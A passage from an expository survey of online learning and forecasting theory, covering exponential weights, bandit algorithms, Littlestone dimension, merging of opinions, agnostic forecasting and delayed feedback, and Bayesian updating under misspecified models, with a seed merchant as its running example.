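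The remedy is to randomize the learner's predictions and require the adversary to fix each outcome before seeing the prediction. The adversary may still know the learner's probabilities. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much randomizing helps. If the best rule makes $k$ mistakes and $k$ is large compared with $d$, the best deterministic learner makes about $2k$ mistakes in the worst case, while a randomized one makes only slightly more than $k$. If the best rule errs a quarter of the time, the deterministic guarantee is therefore no better than guessing. Randomness matters much less in the realizable case, since it can at most halve the number of mistakes.

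### Exponential weights

The standard randomized learner gives each of the $N$ rules a weight of 1. In each round it predicts germination with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by rules that predict germination. After seeing the outcome, it multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by $e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate, so rules lose influence gradually and none is ever eliminated.

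The proof that this works follows the total weight $W_t$, which starts at $N$. Let $p_t$ be the share of the weight on rules that are wrong in round $t$, which is also the learner's probability of a mistake. Then

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}\ =\ 1-p_t+p_te^{-\eta}\ \le\ e^{-\eta p_t+\eta^2/8}.$$

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, the step behind the Hoeffding inequality used for independent examples. Write $P$ for the sum of the $p_t$, which is the learner's expected number of mistakes. Multiplying over all the rounds shows that the final weight is at most $Ne^{-\eta P+\eta^2T/8}$. It is also at least $e^{-\eta M^*}$, because the best rule, with $M^*$ mistakes, still holds that much by itself. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

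$$P-M^*\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to abandon bad rules. A large $\eta$ makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to single outcomes. The best compromise is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, and it yields

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}_T]\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}} .$$

For $T=10{,}000$ and $N=1000$, each mistake reduces a rule's weight by about 7%, and the bound is about 186 extra mistakes, or 1.9% of rounds. With a million rules over the same number of rounds, the bound rises only to 263. With a thousand rules over a million rounds, it is about 1,860, or less than 0.2% of rounds. The proof assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from.

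The 186 is an average over the learner's coin tosses. To get a bound that holds for all but a fraction $\delta$ of tosses, we add $\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)/2}$, a form that *Online Multiclass Boosting* (2017) uses. For $\delta=0.05$ that is about 122 more mistakes. Setting $\eta$ also requires $T$, but if $T$ is unknown, the learner can start with a small guess and restart with double the guess each time it reaches the guessed number of rounds. This increases the bound by a constant factor.

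In general no learner can do better. Suppose that every rule's prediction is a coin flip in every round. No learner then expects fewer than $T/2$ mistakes, but the luckiest of the $N$ rules makes about $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ fewer than that, as Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, shows for the equivalent case of random losses. The learner's regret in this case comes entirely from being compared with a lucky rule.

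### When the cost is smaller

The square root of $T$ is a worst case, as $1/\varepsilon^2$ was for independent examples, and a good rule in the class again brings the cost down. With a different $\eta$, Ben-David and colleagues obtain a regret of at most

$$\sqrt{2M^*\ln N}+\ln N .$$

If the best of the merchant's thousand thresholds makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 124. The bound is 44 if that threshold makes 100 mistakes and 7 if it makes none.

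Ben-David and colleagues also study a setting in which the class does contain the true rule but chance reverses each outcome with probability at most $\gamma$, which is less than one half. They count mistakes against the true rule instead of the noisy outcomes, and the expected number is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{1-2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}} .$$

With a thousand rules and a quarter of the outcomes reversed, the learner makes at most about 52 such mistakes, no matter how long it goes on. So under moderate noise, the regret need not grow with $T$ if one of the rules is correct before the noise is added. The bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches one half, where outcomes are nearly coin flips.

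Regret can also be small when there is misspecification but no noise. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* shows that if a fixed function outside the class determines the outcomes, the regret is at most of the order of the diameter of the class, with no dependence on $T$. The method relies on memorization. With a whole-degree thermometer, the merchant could predict the outcome last seen at each reading, and would then be wrong at most once for each of the 41 readings. The $\sqrt T$ regret appears when the outcomes can change from one round to the next, or when the diameter is infinite.

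### Infinitely many rules

Exponential weights needs a finite list of rules. Ben-David and colleagues showed how to make one for any class with finite Littlestone dimension. For each set of at most $d$ rounds, they build an "expert", a procedure that runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm but reverses the algorithm's prediction in exactly those rounds. The expert feeds its own predictions back to the algorithm as if they were the true outcomes.

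If the Standard Optimal Algorithm had learned from the labels of $f^*$, the best rule in hindsight, it would have disagreed with $f^*$ in at most $d$ rounds. The expert that reverses the algorithm's predictions in exactly those rounds therefore makes the same predictions as $f^*$ in every round. The learner doesn't know in advance which expert that is, but exponential weights can compete with all of them at once. The reduction that Hopkins and colleagues later found for independent examples uses fictional labels in much the same way.

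There are at most about $T^d$ experts, so the regret is at most about $\sqrt{dT\ln T/2}$. For example, the class of rules that each specify a single temperature is infinite, but 10,000 rounds require only 10,001 experts, and the regret is at most about 215.

A class is thus learnable in the agnostic online setting, meaning that its regret can grow more slowly than $T$, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The condition is the same in the realizable setting. *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) extends this equivalence to any number of labels. So dropping realizability again doesn't change which classes are learnable, but it replaces the fixed limit of $d$ mistakes with a regret that grows with $T$.

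Some growth in regret is unavoidable. An adversary can follow a path down a shattered tree, stay at each of the path's $d$ nodes for $T/d$ rounds, and flip a fair coin for every outcome. Any learner is then wrong half the time on average. After each block of $T/d$ rounds, the adversary takes the branch that matches the majority of the block's outcomes, so some rule in the class agrees with the majority in every block. The majority typically exceeds half the block by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{T/d}$, so over $d$ blocks that rule's advantage over the learner is on the order of $\sqrt{dT}$. Ben-David and colleagues calculate that the regret is at least $\sqrt{dT/8}$.

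That left a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$ between the upper and lower bounds on regret. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) closed this gap in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, showing that the optimal regret is $\sqrt{dT}$ up to a constant. They used an online version of uniform convergence, in which an observer keeps a random sample of a stream while an adversary picks each new item knowing which earlier ones the observer kept. For a class of sets with finite Littlestone dimension, a sample of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ items still estimates the frequency of every set in the class to within $\varepsilon$. This is the agnostic sample complexity for independent examples, with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension. Filmus and colleagues later refined the regret bound to order $\sqrt{kd}+d$ when the best rule makes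 $k$ mistakes.

As with halfspaces, computation is a separate problem. With $d=5$ and 10,000 rounds, the construction needs about $10^{20}$ experts, and a more careful count reduces this by only a constant factor. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, observe that most of these experts produce label sequences that no rule in the class could produce. Their algorithm discards such sequences as soon as they arise, using a subroutine that checks whether any rule fits a given list of labelled examples. The number remaining grows like $T$ to the power of the VC dimension, which can be far smaller than $d$. If the VC dimension is 1, about 10,000 sequences remain instead of $10^{20}$.

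This doesn't make the Standard Optimal Algorithm itself practical, because computing Littlestone dimensions is intractable in general. Attias and colleagues can replace it with a learner that only calls the subroutine, but then a quantity exponential in $d$ replaces $d$ in the regret. They also prove that a learner limited to $Q$ calls, with $Q$ much less than $\sqrt T$, has regret at least on the order of $T/Q$.

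### Seeing only the chosen action's result

All these algorithms use each outcome to score every rule. Now suppose the merchant has to soak, chill or dry-sow each batch of seed, and finds out only how the chosen treatment did. This is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A learner that always picks the treatment with the best record may never discover that another has become better.

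Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, adapted exponential weights to this setting. Their motivating example was choosing a route for data packets through a network whose delays follow no stable distribution. The algorithm, Exp3, works with rewards between 0 and 1 and keeps one weight for each of $A$ actions. In each round it does the following:

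1. With probability $1-\gamma$, choose an action in proportion to the weights. With probability $\gamma$ (here an exploration rate), choose one uniformly at random.
2. Divide the reward by the probability $p$ with which the algorithm chose that action, and call the result the action's estimated reward. The estimate for every other action is zero.
3. Multiply each action's weight by $e^{\gamma\hat r/A}$, where $\hat r$ is its estimated reward.

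The division corrects for the missing observations. An action with reward $r$ receives the estimate $r/p$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so the estimate is right on average. But it varies widely, because a reward from an action with a 1% chance of being chosen is multiplied by 100. With a suitable $\gamma$, the expected regret against the best single action is at most $2.63\sqrt{TA\ln A}$. For three treatments and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 480, compared with 74 if the merchant could see how all three treatments would have done. Auer and colleagues proved that every algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{AT}$, and *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) credits Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck with an algorithm that achieves this rate.

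The best single treatment is a weak standard, because the right treatment may depend on the temperature. Suppose that the merchant has 1000 policies, each of which recommends a treatment for every temperature. Running Exp3 with the policies as its "actions" would give a bound of about 22,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, which is useless. Auer and colleagues instead proposed Exp4, which keeps a weight for each policy but estimates rewards for the treatments. If the merchant chills the seed and it does well, every policy that recommended chilling gets credit. The regret against the best policy is then at most

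$$2.63\sqrt{TA\ln N},$$

or about 1,200 in this example. One observation again scores many members of the class, though only those that agree with the chosen action. The number of policies therefore enters only through its logarithm, while the number of actions enters in full. (Running time does grow with the number of policies, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes makes Exp4 very slow for large classes.)

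Theorists settled the best possible rate only in 2025. Satyen Kale had improved the upper bound in 2014 to the order of $\sqrt{TA\ln(N/A)}$, and Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, proved that no learner can improve on that order. In their construction, the policies fall into about $A/2$ groups, each with its own pair of actions, and one policy in one group is right more often than chance by a small margin $\varepsilon$. The learner gets information about a group only by choosing one of that group's actions, and it needs about $\ln(2N/A)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to tell whether the group contains the good policy. It has to spend that many rounds on one group after another. The result disproved an earlier conjecture that the true rate was slightly lower.

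Under bandit feedback, a learner predicts one of $k$ possible labels and is told only whether it was right. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (2013) explains why, with independent examples, this multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly $k$. A learner who guesses labels at random is right about once in $k$ tries, and each correct guess supplies a fully labelled example. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) proves that in the realizable online setting, bandit feedback also raises the optimal number of mistakes by a factor of at most the order of $k$.

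Exp4 has an agnostic guarantee for a learner that chooses actions. The guarantee holds for any finite class of policies, even if none of them is optimal, and for any sequence of rewards. This looks close to the agnostic result for reinforcement learning that Kosoy could not find.

### What the proofs take for granted

Exponential weights updates its weights after every round, so each prediction can draw on all the earlier outcomes. This works well when outcomes arrive quickly, as with seeds that sprout within a week. If a forecast's outcome arrives ten years later, the learner must make ten years of further forecasts before that outcome can change the weights.

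Each prediction also covers only one step. A rule takes the true temperature $x_t$ as input and predicts the outcome that immediately follows. Its next input is another true temperature, so its mistakes never become its inputs. But if a forecaster predicts tomorrow's soil temperature and then uses that prediction to forecast the day after, any error in the first forecast becomes part of the input to the second.

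The regret formula also treats the sequence of losses as fixed, whatever the learner does. Seldin writes the losses as a table with a row for each action and a column for each round, filled in before the first round, so the best action in hindsight is the row with the smallest total. This fits treating a series of different patients but not treating one patient repeatedly, because each treatment changes the patient's condition at the next visit. Many of the bounds still hold if the environment reacts to the learner, but the competitor is then evaluated in the situations that the learner's actions produced. If the merchant lets the greenhouse freeze on the first night and kills every plant, all policies score zero from then on, so the merchant's regret over the remaining days is also zero. Policy regret instead evaluates the competitor in the situations that its own actions would have produced.

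## Can a forecaster match the best model about the distant future?

Agnostic guarantees are limited for forecasts of the distant future because they cover many more events than the next outcome, and the outcomes of these forecasts arrive late. If the forecaster has to be right about every future event, an agnostic guarantee adds nothing to a realizable one. If only the next outcome counts, agnostic forecasting is possible for some large classes but not others. If outcomes arrive a year late, the best possible bounds can be too weak to use.

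### Two standards

Suppose the merchant sows one seed a day and states beforehand the probability that it will germinate. A method that gives this probability after every possible history also determines the probability of any longer run of results, because the probabilities for successive days multiply. The method therefore defines a probability distribution over infinite sequences, and so does whatever process produces the results. In *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases* (2011), Daniil Ryabko uses this fact to compare the realizable setting, where a class of distributions lists the possible truths, with the agnostic setting, where the same class lists the forecasters to compete with.

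Write $\mu$ for the process that produces the results, $\rho$ for the forecaster, and $x_{1..n}$ for the first $n$ results. The stricter standard is the total variation distance between their views of the future,

$$v_n=\sup_A\bigl|\mu(A\mid x_{1..n})-\rho(A\mid x_{1..n})\bigr| .$$

Here $A$ ranges over all events, including "the seed sown on day one million germinates" and "in the long run, more than half of all seeds germinate". The forecaster succeeds if $v_n$ goes to zero with probability 1.

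The more lenient standard is expected average KL divergence,

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\mu(x_t=a\mid x_{1..t-1})\log_2\frac{\mu(x_t=a\mid x_{1..t-1})}{\rho(x_t=a\mid x_{1..t-1})} .$$

This is the average number of bits per day that the forecaster loses by using its own probabilities instead of the true ones. A forecaster that always gives probability one half loses 1 bit a day if the results are certain. The measure covers only forecasts of the next result and averages the loss over days, so the forecaster can succeed even if it is badly wrong on some days, as long as those days become rare.

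### When forecasts merge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that $v_n$ goes to zero whenever $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\rho$. Absolute continuity means that every event with probability zero under $\rho$ also has probability zero under $\mu$, so the forecaster has ruled out nothing that can happen. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) proved the converse in a paper published in a journal in 1994 as *Weak and strong merging of opinions*. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the converse with the added condition that the forecaster gives positive probability to every finite history that can occur.

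The condition is easy to meet with a short list of models. If the merchant has 1000 models and one of them is true, the merchant can average them with equal weights. An event with probability $q$ under the true model then has probability at least $q/1000$ under the average, so the average rules out nothing that can happen. Statisticians call such an average a Bayesian mixture.

The proof, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out in full, follows the likelihood ratio

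$$Z_n=\frac{\mu(x_{1..n})}{\rho(x_{1..n})} .$$

Under absolute continuity, this ratio converges to a finite, positive limit. Between day $n$ and a later day $m$, it changes by the factor $Z_m/Z_n$, which compares the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\rho$ give to the results of those days. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, that factor is close to 1 for nearly every continuation, however long, so the two distributions give nearly the same probability to every future event. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

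### Why coins are too hard

Now suppose that each seed germinates independently with the same unknown probability $p$, which could be any number from 0 to 1. This class of models is about as simple as an infinite class gets, but no forecaster can predict all of its members in total variation.

Let $T_p$ be the event that the long-run share of germinating seeds is exactly $p$. If $p is the true probability, $T_p$ has probability 1, so absolute continuity requires $\rho(T_p)>0$ for every $p$. But these events exclude one another, so at most ten of them can have probability above 1/10, at most a hundred can have probability above 1/100, and so on. Therefore only countably many of them can have positive probability, while there are uncountably many values of $p$. For all other values of $p$, the forecaster gives $T_p$ probability zero even though it is certain when $p$ is the true probability,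 and $v_n$ equals 1 for every $n$.

Even if it doesn't matter whether the long-run share is exactly 0.65, the same problem arises over finite horizons. Suppose that half of all seeds germinate, and that the merchant has sown 10,000 and uses the observed share as the probability. That share is typically off by about 0.005. Over the next 100 seeds, the merchant's expected count is off by half a seed, compared with a chance variation of 5 seeds, and the total variation distance between the forecast and the true distribution is about 0.04. Over the next 10,000 seeds, the error and the chance variation are both 50, and the distance is about 0.38. Over the next million, the error is 5,000 and the chance variation only 500, so the distance is nearly 1. To keep the distance small, the merchant needs a record much longer than the horizon.

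Next-day forecasts don't have this problem. Laplace's rule, which gives probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ successes in $n$ trials, converges to the true probability $p$, whatever it is. QuantEcon simulates two forecasters who start with probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89 for a coin whose true probability of heads is 0.65. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but the total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future is still 0.23. That distance also shrinks to zero eventually, so the two forecasters come to agree with each other, but each stays at distance 1 from the truth.

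If the merchant fixes the horizon in advance and the truth is on a list of 1000 models, there is a usable bound. The equal-weight mixture loses at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, over all next-day forecasts combined. To handle forecasts of the next $\ell$ days, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, split time into $\ell$ interleaved sequences. The forecast periods within each sequence do not overlap, so its total loss is also at most 10 bits. For 30-day forecasts, the losses across all sequences total at most 300 bits, or 0.03 bits per forecast over 10,000 days. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence in natural units, so the typical distance between the forecast and the true distribution over the next 30 days is at most about 0.10. The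 argument fails for an infinite horizon because it would require infinitely many sequences.

### Three problems

Ryabko distinguishes three things one might ask of a forecaster, given a class of distributions:

1. In the *realizable problem*, some member of the class produces the data. The forecaster's error must go to zero whichever member it is.
2. In what he later called the *middle case*, the truth may lie outside the class, but some member's error goes to zero on it. The forecaster's error must then go to zero as well.
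3. In the *fully agnostic problem*, the truth can be anything. The forecaster's long-run error must be no greater than that of any member.

In a Markov chain, the next result depends only on the current one. The realizable case assumes that the weather is a Markov chain, which few people believe. The middle case assumes only that some Markov chain predicts the weather well, which someone might believe. The agnostic problem is to find a forecaster that exploits whatever Markovian pattern the weather has, without assuming even that. A solution to the agnostic problem always solves the middle case, and a solution to the middle case always solves the realizable one.

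Ryabko proves that all three problems coincide under total variation. The distance $v_n$ always converges to either 0 or 1, so Ryabko's worst-case loss is 1 if there is any chance that the distance converges to 1, and 0 otherwise. Any forecaster can match a member of the class with loss 1. A member with loss 0 dominates the truth, meaning that the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to it, so a forecaster that dominates every member of the class also dominates the truth and has loss 0. The agnostic guarantee therefore follows from the realizable one, but a forecaster gains nothing from using a model that is only nearly right. For example, if the true germination probability is 0.65, models with probabilities 0.6501 and 0.1 both have loss 1.

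### What the lenient standard allows

Average KL divergence does give partial credit to models that are nearly right, and under it the three problems have different answers. The proofs use the fact that every forecaster loses at least 1 bit a day on some sequence of ones and zeros. An adversary can produce such a sequence by choosing, each day, the result that the forecaster considers less likely. No forecaster can therefore beat a fair coin on every sequence.

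Suppose that for every infinite sequence $t$, the class contains a forecaster whose script is $t$. It gives the next entry in the script probability 2/3 as long as the results have followed the script, and after the first departure it always gives probability 1/2. If the data are exactly $t$, this forecaster loses $\log_2(3/2)$, or 0.585 bits a day. An agnostic forecaster would have to do as well on every sequence, which is impossible. The middle case is easy for this class, though, because a member's average error vanishes only if the data are sure to leave its script and then behave, on average, like coin flips. Always giving probability 1/2 predicts such data just as well.

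The middle case also fails if the members become more confident as they go. If each member gives its $n$th scripted entry probability $1-1/(n+1)$, its total loss after $n$ days on data that follow the script is $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or about 10 bits after 1000 days. Its average error goes to zero, so a solution to the middle case would have to predict every sequence. The realizable problem remains solvable because when a member of this class produces the data, the chance that the data still follow the script after $n$ days is $1/(n+1)$, and once they leave it, the results are coin flips.

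These classes are artificial, but the obstacle is a general one. Probabilities add up to 1, so a forecaster can give probability $2^{-\alpha n}$ or more to at most $2^{\alpha n}$ of the $2^n$ possible histories. The members of a class don't share a budget in this way, and together they can do well on far more histories than any single forecaster can. For a version of the agnostic problem that scores forecasters on individual sequences, Ryabko turns this into an exact criterion. With two possible results, the problem is solvable if and only if, for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the set of sequences on which the best member loses at most $\alpha$ bits a day has Hausdorff dimension at most $\alpha$. (Hausdorff dimension measures the size of infinite sets, and the set of all sequences has dimension 1.)

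**Finite memory.** Ryabko shows that the agnostic problem is solvable for the class of all finite-memory processes, in which the probabilities for the next result depend only on the last $k$ results, for some $k$. A process with a three-day memory needs eight numbers, one germination probability for each pattern of three results. There are uncountably many such processes, but those with rational probabilities form a countable list, and they come as close as one likes to all the others. Let $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ be that list, and let $\rho$ be their mixture with positive weights $w_k$ that add up to 1. Since $\rho(x_{1..n})\ge w_k\,\mu_k(x_{1..n})$,

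$$-\log_2\rho(x_{1..n})\ \le\ -\log_2\mu_k(x_{1..n})+\log_2\frac{1}{w_k}$$

on every sequence whatsoever. A model with a weight of one in a million thus costs the mixture at most 20 bits, or 0.002 bits a day over 10,000 days. This is a real agnostic guarantee for a rich class, with no assumption about where the data come from. It covers only the next result, however, and the extra cost has no upper limit across the class, since complicated models may have tiny weights.

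In a stationary process, a pattern of results has the same probability at any time. Boris Ryabko solved the realizable problem for this class in 1988. His forecaster is a mixture of forecasters for each length of memory. It works because, once the recent past is known, the more distant past helps less and less in predicting the next result. He also showed that the averaging over days is essential, since no forecaster's daily error goes to zero for every stationary process.

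The agnostic problem for this class has no solution. Suppose a machine plays a tape with an endless sequence $t$ of ones and zeros. After each entry it continues with probability 2/3, and otherwise it clicks and rewinds to the start. Once the machine has been running for a long time, its output is a stationary process. If the data are the tape played straight through without a click, a forecaster that uses the machine's probabilities loses about 0.585 bits per entry. There is such a machine for every tape, but for any given forecaster there is a tape on which it loses at least 1 bit per entry.

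The 2011 paper left open whether the middle case is solvable for stationary processes. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process*, proved that it is not, using a machine that rewinds less often the further it gets. From entry $j$ it continues with probability $j^2/(j+1)^2$. Plays average about 1.6 entries, so the machine can still be stationary. But on its own tape it loses only about 21 bits over the first 1000 entries, and its average error goes to zero. So for each sequence, some stationary process predicts it almost perfectly, and no forecaster can match all of these processes. These machines are hidden Markov chains, for which the middle case is solvable if the number of hidden states is finite.

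Assuming that the data are stationary is a strong assumption, but requiring only that the competing models be stationary restricts them very little. Dropping realizability doesn't change which classes are learnable in classification and online prediction, but in forecasting it means that the class of stationary processes, one of the most important in statistics, is no longer learnable.

### Are mixtures enough?

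Most of these positive results use a mixture of members of the class. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009) shows that in the realizable setting, if some forecaster's error goes to zero on every member of a class, so does the error of some mixture of countably many members. Ryabko's 2011 paper extends this to the middle case. His *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) also covers classes on which even the best forecaster's error stays above zero, such as classes of processes that change abruptly at unpredictable times.

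His book *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2019) adds a finite-time bound. For any forecaster, there is a mixture whose loss after $n$ steps exceeds the forecaster's by at most $8\log n$ plus a smaller term, on data from any member of the class. Over 10,000 days, the $8\log n$ term is a little over 100 bits, or about 0.01 bits a day. *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018) shows that in some cases no constant bounds the gap.

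Mixtures can fail badly in the agnostic setting. Ryabko conjectured this in 2011 and proved it in *Things Bayes can't do* (2016). In one example, the class is built from all sequences in which one third of the results are ones. For each sequence, the class contains a forecaster that gives "one" a probability of 1/3 as long as the data follow that sequence, and predicts a third symbol forever once the data depart from it. Each forecaster loses 0.918 bits a day on its own sequence. A forecaster that always gives "one" a probability of 1/3 does equally well on all these sequences, but it isn't in the class.

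A mixture has to divide its weight among uncountably many members. After $n$ days, the members that still fit the data typically hold only about $2^{-0.918n}$ of the original weight, even with the best choice of weights. Each of those members also gives the data a probability of about $2^{-0.918n}$. The mixture's probability for the data is roughly the product of these two factors, so it loses about 1.84 bits a day. That is twice the loss of the coin, and worse than guessing evenly among the three symbols, which loses 1.58 bits a day.

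Ryabko concludes that it is better to choose a class large enough to contain the truth, even if no forecaster can then bring the error to zero. A countable class doesn't need to contain the truth, because the bound with $\log_2(1/w_k)$ holds on all data. For very large classes, following the advice means restoring realizability, which doesn't help someone who doubts that any class they could write down contains the truth.

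### When the outcome arrives a year late

An agnostic forecaster that needs forecasts at only one fixed horizon could skip the next-day forecasts and score the distant ones directly. Suppose the merchant stores a packet of seed every day and forecasts whether the seed will germinate after a year in the shed. The merchant has 1000 rules for making this forecast, and each result arrives only after a delay of $D = 365$ further forecasts.

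Exponential weights, the method that lowers a rule's weight after each mistake, still works if the merchant runs $D+1$ separate copies of it in rotation. The first copy forecasts on days 1, 367, 733 and so on, and each copy learns its last result just before its next turn. A copy makes $T/(D+1)$ forecasts, so the total regret is at most

$$(D+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{D+1}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{2}}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{(D+1)\,T\ln N}{2}} .$$

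For ten years of daily forecasts with $N=1000$, the bound on the average excess loss per forecast is 0.59, compared with 0.03 without the delay. A bound of 0.59 is useless, because a merchant who tosses a coin is wrong half the time on average and so has an expected excess of at most 0.5. Each of the 366 copies has made only about ten forecasts, far too few to choose among a thousand rules. The merchant would have to keep forecasting for about 3,660 years to bring the bound down to 0.03.

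A cleverer algorithm would not help much in the worst case. *On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (Weinberger and Ordentlich, 2002) proves that splitting the sequence in this way minimizes the worst-case regret when there are finitely many actions and outcomes. *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019) gives the optimal rate as $\sqrt{T(D+1)}$, ignoring the dependence on $N$. No algorithm can do much better, because an adversary could toss a coin once every 366 days and use it for every result in that block. The merchant sees none of the block's results until the block is over, so ten years contain only about ten separate events to learn from, each of which determines the results of 366 forecasts.

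Real forecasts can come close to this. Packets stored on neighbouring days spend almost the whole year in the same shed, and one hot summer can ruin them all. Ten years of daily forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

Scoring by log-loss runs into the same problem. Without delay, a mixture of 1000 forecasters loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them, however long it runs. With 366 copies of the mixture, the limit on this extra loss rises to about 3,650 bits. Over ten years of daily forecasts, that is 1 bit per forecast, the same as the total loss of a forecaster that always says one half.

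If the problem were realizable, one of the merchant's models would describe the shed's daily conditions and their effect on the seed exactly. Each day's readings would help to identify that model, and the merchant could use it to calculate next year's forecast without waiting a year to test it. Without realizability, a model with an excellent record of next-day forecasts may forecast next year poorly, and the merchant can find out only by waiting.

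Delay also does less harm under milder assumptions. If the results are independent draws from one distribution, a late result is as informative as a prompt one, so the merchant is only a year behind. After ten years the merchant has nine years of results, and the bound for independent examples gives 95% confidence that the rule that did best on them is within about 8 percentage points of the best rule. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) surveys results of this kind, in which a delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

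More recent work deals with delays that vary. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) studies learners that choose a point in a continuous space. It splits their regret into the part they would have without delay and a part that depends on how far their predictions drift. If such a learner sees only the loss of the point it chose, the delays add a term on the order of the square root of their sum. With a constant delay $D$, that sum is about $DT$, so the added term is still about $\sqrt{DT}$. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016) proves that a learner's forecasts eventually converge even when delays have no upper limit, but it assumes a stochastic setting rather than arbitrary sequences. Shalizi's 2009 theorem, the one agnostic result for long-term forecasting that Kosoy knew of, also requires the data to be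 regular over time.

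## What can be proved if the process is regular but every model is wrong?

Ryabko's impossibility result for stationary processes concerns a forecaster that has to match a huge class of models on any data. If the data instead come from a process regular enough for each model's average loss to converge, a Bayesian mixture does as well in the long run as the best model it contains, even if every model is wrong. But this can take a very long time, and regularity is a strong assumption in a changing world.

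### Independent data

Suppose the merchant has two models of a new variety of seed. One gives every seed a probability of 0.8 of germinating, and the other gives it 0.2. The true probability is 0.6. The merchant starts with even odds and updates by Bayes' rule, so each germination multiplies the odds on the first model by 4 and each failure divides them by 4. The log odds therefore move up or down by 2 bits with each seed, and because 60% of seeds germinate, they rise by 0.4 bits per seed on average. After 100 seeds the odds are about $2^{40}$ to 1, and the merchant is nearly certain of the first model, even though it is false.

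It is at least the better of the two. Its KL divergence from the truth is 0.15 bits per seed, against 0.55 for the 0.2 model, and the odds grow by the difference, 0.4 bits per seed.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general result of this kind for independent data. Under certain conditions, the posterior (the learner's probabilities for the models after seeing the data) concentrates on the models closest to the truth in KL divergence, a set he called the asymptotic carrier. If there are several such models, the posterior need not settle on fixed probabilities for them. Suppose the true probability of germination is 0.5, so that the merchant's two models are equally bad. After 10,000 seeds, the numbers of germinations and failures typically differ by about 100, which puts the odds at $2^{200}$ to 1 in favour of one of the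 models. The merchant is nearly always certain of one model, but which one it is keeps changing as more seeds are planted.

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the concentration result to models with infinitely many parameters, still for independent data.

Misspecification also slows learning. The first version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows this with the 0.2 and 0.8 models. After 50 seeds, the chance that the posterior does not favour the better model is about 10% if the truth is 0.6, compared with about two in a million if the truth is 0.8.

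### Shalizi's theorem for dependent data

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, dropped the assumption of independence. Let $p(x_{1..t})$ be the probability that the true process gives to the first $t$ results, and $f_\theta(x_{1..t})$ the probability that hypothesis $\theta$ gives them. The divergence rate

$$h(\theta)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\,\mathbb{E}\log_2\frac{p(x_{1..t})}{f_\theta(x_{1..t})}$$

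is the number of bits per day that $\theta$ loses to the truth in the long run. The main assumption about the process, called relative asymptotic equipartition, is that the same limit holds without the expectation. With probability 1, a single history is enough to reveal each hypothesis's average loss. This takes over the role that the law of large numbers plays for independent data.

The rest of the argument is about which terms shrink fastest. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of $\theta$ is its prior weight times $f_\theta/p$, divided by the average of $f_\theta/p$ over the prior. The numerator shrinks like $2^{-t\,h(\theta)}$. The denominator averages many such terms, and the ones that shrink most slowly should come to dominate it, so it shrinks like $2^{-t\,h_{\min}}$, where $h_{\min}$ is the lowest divergence rate in the class. (Strictly, it is the lowest rate after ignoring sets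 of hypotheses with prior probability zero.) Dividing one by the other gives the theorem:

$$\frac1t\log_2\pi_t(\theta)\ \longrightarrow\ -\bigl(h(\theta)-h_{\min}\bigr),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the posterior density. A hypothesis that loses 0.1 bits a day more than the best one has its weight halved about every ten days.

The denominator is also the probability that the whole mixture assigned to the record, divided by the record's probability under the true process. The mixture's average loss therefore converges to $h_{\min}$, which is an agnostic guarantee.

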